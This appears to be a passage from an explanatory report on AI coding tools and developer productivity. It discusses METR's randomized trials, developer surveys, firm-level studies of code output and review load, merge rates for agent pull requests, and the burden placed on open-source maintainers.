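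Hasty acceptance of AI-generated code probably mattered less. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, and all of them said they had to modify it. After colleagues reviewed their work, the developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when AI had been allowed and 9 minutes when it had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study would not have counted flaws that surfaced months later.

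Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, has described where some of the time went. He maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and did nine of his 19 tasks with AI allowed. When he asked Cursor's agent for large numbers of similar tests, it ignored conventions that were plain from the existing tests. He checked each attempt and refined his prompt until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row. Then the session would go wrong, and he had to start a new one with the same prompt. He had estimated that one test-writing task would take an hour, but it took 4 hours 20 minutes.

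That task might have taken even longer by hand. Denicola also misjudged tasks he did without AI. He expected one repair to take 20 minutes, and it took 6. Because of errors like this, the trial needed many tasks to detect an average effect. Denicola found repetitive work more engaging when he treated it as a game of getting the agent to do everything, but he did not think it went faster.

The slowdown is puzzling because developers did not have to use AI. They could choose it only for tasks where they expected it to help, and stop when it didn't. If they had correctly judged the chance of success and how long each prompt would take, and cared only about time, having the option should not have slowed them down on average. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI among the five factors that probably contributed. Some developers also said that taking part in a study led them to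 use AI more than was productive. Others found that work took less effort with AI, and 69% of developers kept using Cursor afterwards. They may have been trading speed for ease, mostly without knowing it.

Inexperience with the tool is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Leaving out each developer's first few tasks with AI made little difference, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including that developer brought the estimated effect for the experienced group to roughly zero.

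### The 2026 update

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten came from the first trial, and the 47 new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
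| New recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The announcement calls the first result "a speedup of -18%", meaning that the tasks took 18% less time, though it is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against presenting the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable.

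The returning developers' result differs greatly from the original 19% slowdown, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. The small gain among new recruits is more surprising, because the first trial suggested that AI should help more on small, new projects. With intervals this wide, the difference between returning developers and new recruits may be due to chance.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would prohibit it for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

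Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three, for an overall saving of 18.5%. If the developer withholds those three from the experiment, the measured saving will be only 5%, even if the other seven are carefully randomised. The 30–50% in METR's survey is a share of developers, not of tasks, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the gain is missing.

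AI would probably have saved more time on the withheld tasks, as the argument assumes, so their absence probably hides part of the gain. Developers were badly wrong about AI's overall effect in 2025, but they were better at predicting where it would help most. In the first trial, AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more. For the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks that developers expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

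TFD made a rough estimate of how much missing tasks and developers could have lowered the measured time saving. It assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that they resembled those that gained most, which raised the estimated saving for the whole sample from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, and no reanalysis can recover the times for tasks that nobody submitted.

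After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people dropped the tasks that were proving slow by hand, the remaining manual times would be too short and AI would look less useful than it was. Some developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Others said the quality of the finished work differed, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the times were not always for comparable work.

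METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Denicola had expected parallel agents to bring larger gains, because a stuck agent matters less when the programmer is reviewing another agent's work. An experiment that times one task at a time is badly suited to measuring those gains.

### Comparing two models

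Studies can avoid losing participants by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and eight hours of active human time to do it. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

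This design solves two problems of the earlier experiment. Nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best, and counting only active human time excludes time when an agent is working alone. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the advantage of one model over another. Its tasks, people and measures also differed from those behind the February figures, so combining the two to estimate Fable 5's advantage over manual work would be a mistake.

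The 1.8 ratio also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. Suppose the Opus group made 95% of its improvement in the first five hours and spent the last three on the remaining 5%. Fable users who did only slightly better at every stage could then reach the same final result hours earlier. The ratio would be large even though the two groups' scripts ran at nearly the same speed. Running time is also easy to measure, so people and agents get quick feedback on each change, whereas much everyday programming lacks such a clear target.

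### From faster coding to a faster week

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so even a large gain there may shorten the working week only a little. In a note from July, METR (2026) uses a standard economic model for this. If a researcher spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and AI makes coding g times as fast, their total output rises by a factor of

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

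Here σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. At σ = 0 it can't replace any, because each piece of work needs code, meetings and design in fixed proportions. The formula then becomes 1 / (β/g + 1 − β), and the work outside coding soon limits the gain.

Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) cites a survey in which developers spent 16% of their time writing code. With β at 0.16, doubling coding speed raises total output by about 9% at σ = 0 and 12% at σ = 1, where the formula approaches g^β.

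The result depends heavily on β, the share of time spent coding before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used this kind of model to argue that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. At σ = 1, people don't change how they divide their time, so eight times the code means that g is 8. Output then more than doubles if coding took over a third of their time beforehand, but rises by only about 40% if it took 16%. Kwa's argument also depends on eight times the code representing eight times the coding work. Becker and colleagues chose to time tasks defined in advance partly because AI can produce longer code without adding functionality.

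### Savings that people feel

Programmers who report saving time are comparing the time a task took with their own estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. After the 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI, this implies that they thought it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, but the trial's estimate was 100. Someone who spent 20 hours a week on such tasks with AI would report saving 5 hours while losing more than 3.

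The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, both with AI and without. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Easier work may feel faster. People may also remember the code that appeared in seconds better than the minutes spent on failed attempts, though the trial did not test this.

Surveys that ask developers how many hours AI saves them depend on the same comparison. Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, reported in 2025 that 68% of developers were saving more than ten hours a week with AI. It ran the survey in March of that year, during METR's trial, in which developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of the time.

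The wording made large answers likely. The survey asked about hours saved on "manual tasks", and the published answers were:

| Hours saved per week | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

Atlassian's survey had no separate answers for saving no time or losing time. Taking the middle of each range gives an average saving of about 15 hours a week. But if writing code takes 16% of a 40-hour week, even an assistant that did all of it instantly would save only 6.4 hours. The rest would have to come from other work, such as searching for information and writing documentation. Large savings are possible because Atlassian asked about the whole working week, but the average doesn't measure a gain in coding speed.

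The 2025 figure also can't be compared with the 2024 figure, because the 2024 survey asked how helpful AI was for productivity, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Atlassian says that only 38% of developers reported any time saving in 2024. This matches the share who answered "moderately" or better, and leaves out another 32% who found AI slightly helpful.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as 25%. The fall is too large to be sampling error, but the surveys reached different people. The 2025 sample had 3,500 respondents, half of them managers, while the 2026 sample had just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders. Treating the fall as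 a trend would require checking that both surveys asked similar groups the same question with the same answer options.

Press accounts also differ on what the 2026 respondents said about friction in their work. InfoQ reports that 28% noticed less friction than before AI, while Inside IT reports that 72% had more. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% probably includes people who noticed no change.

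Assistants improved so much during the year that they are unlikely to have become less useful. People may instead be comparing their week with last year's, when they already had AI, rather than with work done by hand, or they may have become more aware of the assistant's drawbacks. In the 2026 survey, 87% agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing it.

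## Costs passed to reviewers, maintainers and firms

Much of the extra reviewing falls on people other than the programmer who prompted the assistant. Suppose a programmer submits the date filter without noticing that it leaves out the orders from 31 March. Checking it first would have taken 10 minutes and repairing it 5. A reviewer needs 20 minutes to read the change, 5 to explain a fault and 10 to read a corrected version, while a repair after the merge takes 90 (all illustrative). The cost, and who bears it, depends on when the flaw comes to light:

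| | Author | Reviewer | Whoever repairs it later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author finds the flaw before submitting | 15 min | 20 min | 0 | 35 min |
| Reviewer finds it and the author repairs it | 5 min | 35 min | 0 | 40 min |
| Reviewer finds it but the author never responds | 0 | 25 min | 0 | 25 min |
| Nobody finds it before the merge | 0 | 20 min | 90 min | 110 min |

The author spends no time in the two worst cases. If the author never responds, the reviewer has spent 25 minutes and the shop still has no filter. If nobody finds the flaw, the shop works from wrong totals until someone, often a colleague, traces the error. As in the earlier example where others bear half the burden, a check that saves time overall may not be worth the author's time.

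### Code and finished work at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how much of the extra code becomes finished work. They used records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The records cover code, meetings and "issues", which are tasks that firms assign to developers and mark as resolved once the work is in use.

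In the August version of the paper, adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues and completed projects rose only slightly, and neither rise was statistically significant. The estimates ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. Reviews also took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

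The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. If pull requests rise from 100 to 140 at the adopters and from 100 to 115 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 25 pull requests. This is right only if the adopters would also have risen to 115 without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if, say, firms tended to buy agents just as they started an ambitious new product, because their pull requests and review times might then have risen anyway.

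A revision in November covers fewer firms, 655, but runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main figures:

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; gains above 12% ruled out | 13.7% more, borderline significant |

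The best estimate of the gain in output is now higher than August's 12% ceiling, so that figure should not be treated as a fixed limit. Resolved issues still rose by well under half as much as pull requests. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

Outside these firms, too, large increases in code came with smaller increases in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their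 total use in the first three months did not.

### How review becomes the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which AI affects both how fast people code and how good the code is. The mechanism is easier to see with a small example. Suppose a team has 300 hours a week for writing and reviewing changes, and divides the time so that it reviews everything it writes (the hours are illustrative):

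| | Hours to write a change | Hours to review it | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| Agents halve the writing time | 2 | 2 | 75 |
| Each change also needs more review | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Writing takes no time at all | 0 | 3 | 100 |

Halving the writing time raises output by half. But most of that gain disappears if the code is also worse, and reviewers write more comments and send more of it back. Even if writing code took no time, this team could not complete more than 100 changes a week, because reviewing them would use all 300 hours.

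The team gets these results only if people move from writing to reviewing. If they still spent 200 hours a week writing and 100 reviewing, they would write 100 changes but review only 33, fewer than before they had agents. The other 67 would wait for review.

Firms seem to have moved people from coding to review. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the combined total stayed the same, review's share rose from about a third to about half.

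Review labour rose only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which implies about 6% more labour per pull request. Time to approval rose far more, so much of the added delay is probably waiting, either for a reviewer to start or for the author to respond, though this comparison combines separate estimates. Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

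The November version also simulates the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Both figures depend on how well the model describes tools that don't exist yet, but the plateau has the same cause as the limit of 100 changes in the example.

### Delay or thinner review

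A firm with too many changes to review can let them wait or review them less thoroughly. Woodruff wrote that most teams do the latter and rubber-stamp changes, but he withdrew the claim after reading the November results, in which reviews became slower and drew more comments. He added that firms paying for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most.

Review became thinner at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of roughly 50% to each developer's own use of AI,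 and can't tell how much of the rest of the increase came from AI.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

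Although those shares fell, reviewers had more work because there were three times as many pull requests. They commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

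The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company measured success by counting merged pull requests, which leaves out both this spending and the reviewers' time.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

On GitHub, anyone can see whether maintainers merge an agent's work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked at the 8,106 in the same dataset that were meant to fix something, and separated those that maintainers had closed from those still open:

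| Agent | All pull requests: merged | Fixes: merged | Fixes: closed | Fixes: still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 81.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 68.4% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 57.4% | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 42.9% | 54.0% | 3.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| All five | 71.5% | 65.0% | 26.1% | 8.9% |

Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate of 71.5% mostly reflects its results. The rate for the other four agents together is 51%. The dataset dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. It is also not a fair basis for ranking the five agents, because people may give them different work. In addition, an agent's failures are publicly visible if it opens a pull request before it starts coding, but not if it waits for the user's approval.

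For the same reason, a merge rate doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds across everything people ask it to do. Huang, Reyna and colleagues cite an agent built into an issue tracker that succeeded completely in only 8% of its runs.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) provides the closest comparison with human work. Maintainers merged 475 of 567 pull requests made with an agent (84%) and 516 of 567 made by people (91%). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that the agent was Claude Code and that the human pull requests came from the same authors and projects, so the gap isn't simply due to weaker programmers relying on agents. It could still reflect which tasks the programmers chose to delegate.

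Merge rates also vary by task. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation but 64% of fixes and 55% of attempts to make a program faster. Rejected changes tended to be larger, and each additional failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Faulty code accounts for a minority of rejections. Alam and colleagues read 326 fixes that maintainers had closed without merging. In 39%, the cause was technical, mostly failing tests or a wrong or incomplete fix. In 30%, the project no longer needed the fix, usually because another pull request had already solved the problem. Most of the rest stalled or ended in review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports similar proportions for 353 rejections. The agent visibly failed in 35.7%, the project's workflow was the cause in 31.2%, and no reason was visible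 in 33.1%.

A duplicate change can waste a reviewer's time even if the code is good, because the reviewer has to read enough of it to see that it repeats another change.

### Absent authors and absent reviewers

A pull request can go quiet because the author gives up or because the reviewer never answers. You can usually tell which from the last event in the record. If a reviewer had asked for a correction, the author abandoned the change, and if the author had submitted one, the reviewer neglected it.

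The most widely cited figure combines abandoned and unreviewed pull requests. In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, Ehsani and colleagues classed 228 (38%) as "abandoned/not reviewed", meaning that no person had meaningfully interacted with them. The sample had roughly equal numbers from each coding agent, so the 38% doesn't describe rejected pull requests in general.

Alam and colleagues used finer categories. In 4.6% of their closed fixes, the agent had asked for a review and nobody responded, which is neglect by the reviewer. Another 5.5% had an unfinished review, 9.2% closed automatically after inactivity, and 4.0% closed without explanation. Either side could have been responsible in these last three groups, which total 18.7% of the sample. Devin accounted for 27 of the 30 automatic closures, so they may reflect how people used one product more than how authors usually behave.

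These four categories add up to 23%, still well below 38%. Part of the difference probably comes from duplicates. Ehsani and colleagues counted a duplicate only if a maintainer mentioned the other pull request, while Alam and colleagues also searched linked issues for duplicates. A duplicate that a maintainer closed without comment would therefore count as reviewer neglect in the first study but not in the second.

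The 8.9% of fixes that were still open are different again. Some were probably only days old when the researchers collected the data.

Contributors can also abandon pull requests because reviewers neglect them. In *the final bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes projects in which pull requests wait so long that they no longer fit the current code, and by then their creators may have lost the motivation to update them. The record would then end with the author not responding, although the reviewer's delay came first. A volunteer who ignores a pull request may be using limited time sensibly, since nobody asked for the change.

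### Repairs after the merge

Merged code can still contain defects that need repair, as in Patel and colleagues' study, but the evidence so far does not show that the rate of such repairs has risen generally. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), agents' pull requests in popular projects had security warning signs no more often than human ones and needed no more follow-up work per line. This may be because the agents write cautious code, or because people give them small, well-defined tasks.

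The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. The odds that someone later reversed a pull request's changes were half as high for the best agent as for people, and 31% higher for the worst. If people reverse 2% of human changes, they would reverse about 1% of the best agent's and 2.6% of the worst agent's.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise either. But the total number of pull requests grew, so the number of reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level. Counting reversals also misses many defects, including any that nobody has noticed yet.

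A survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA team, described in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, is less reassuring. Greater use of AI was associated with more frequent rollbacks and patches after release. A survey can pick up problems in running systems that aren't visible in the code's history, but it can't show that AI caused them.

### Maintainers and colleagues

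Firms can pay people to review and can hold an author responsible for bad work. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, usually can't do either. If a contributor spends 5 minutes generating a change and a maintainer spends 20 reading it, and one change in ten is worth merging, maintainers spend 200 minutes reading for each useful change.

Rewards can make the imbalance worse. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws. According to *Vibe Coding*, its creator, Daniel Stenberg, closed the scheme after six years because AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. He also says skilled people have used AI well, finding deep security flaws that no earlier tool had caught. The Rust project banned "vibecoded" contributions, while the Linux kernel requires contributors to label AI-assisted work.

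These cases show that the burden is real in some prominent projects, but not how common it is. There is some broader evidence. A study by Xu, Medappa and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that the added output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, described by Scientific American, indicated that open-source developers with AI spent more time writing code and less time reviewing and managing issues. If so, AI increases the amount of code to check while reducing the time developers spend checking it.

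Scientific American reports that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, found engineers at one technology company helping co-workers who had vibe-coded incomplete software. The article gives no figure for the time this took.

A report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that tracks engineering work, found 27.2% more merged pull requests and 19.6% more commits outside normal hours. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Neither result proves that AI was the cause, and Multitudes' interviews suggest that employers' higher expectations contributed.

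### Reasons why output may still catch up

The gap between code and output may be temporary. Firms designed their review, testing and release processes for code that people wrote, and new technology often brings benefits only after firms reorganise. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, suggested that it might be too soon to see the results.

The 2026 evidence gives this view some support. The company studied by He and colleagues approached its target only in the tenth month, after it had rebuilt its review process, and its developers gained more as they used AI more. Chen and Stratton's estimate for resolved issues also rose between August and November, though the sample changed as well. But a firm that depends on old code may gain little from AI even if it reorganises its reviews. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's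 pull requests by 44% in newer repositories but by only 12% in those created before 2022, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

Counts of resolved issues could also miss improvements. Jellyfish points out that developers may spend the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, which doesn't add to the count. Chen and Stratton partly addressed this by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer to resolve. The average predicted time did not change, so firms don't appear to be resolving fewer but larger issues. But predicted time doesn't measure quality, so a well-tested date filter counts the same as a careless one. Large improvements in quality should eventually reduce bug reports, but according to Woodruff, the number per developer did not change significantly.

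Automated review might relieve the bottleneck more directly, and it is spreading quickly. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. In a trial at Jellyfish, 18 engineers more than doubled their number of pull requests after the company turned on automated review. But the company says the engineers did not write more code and only "started shipping it differently".

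In the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted automated review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing, and approval took longer after firms adopted agents. Approval might have taken even longer without the tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, but the time from first commit to merge still increased.
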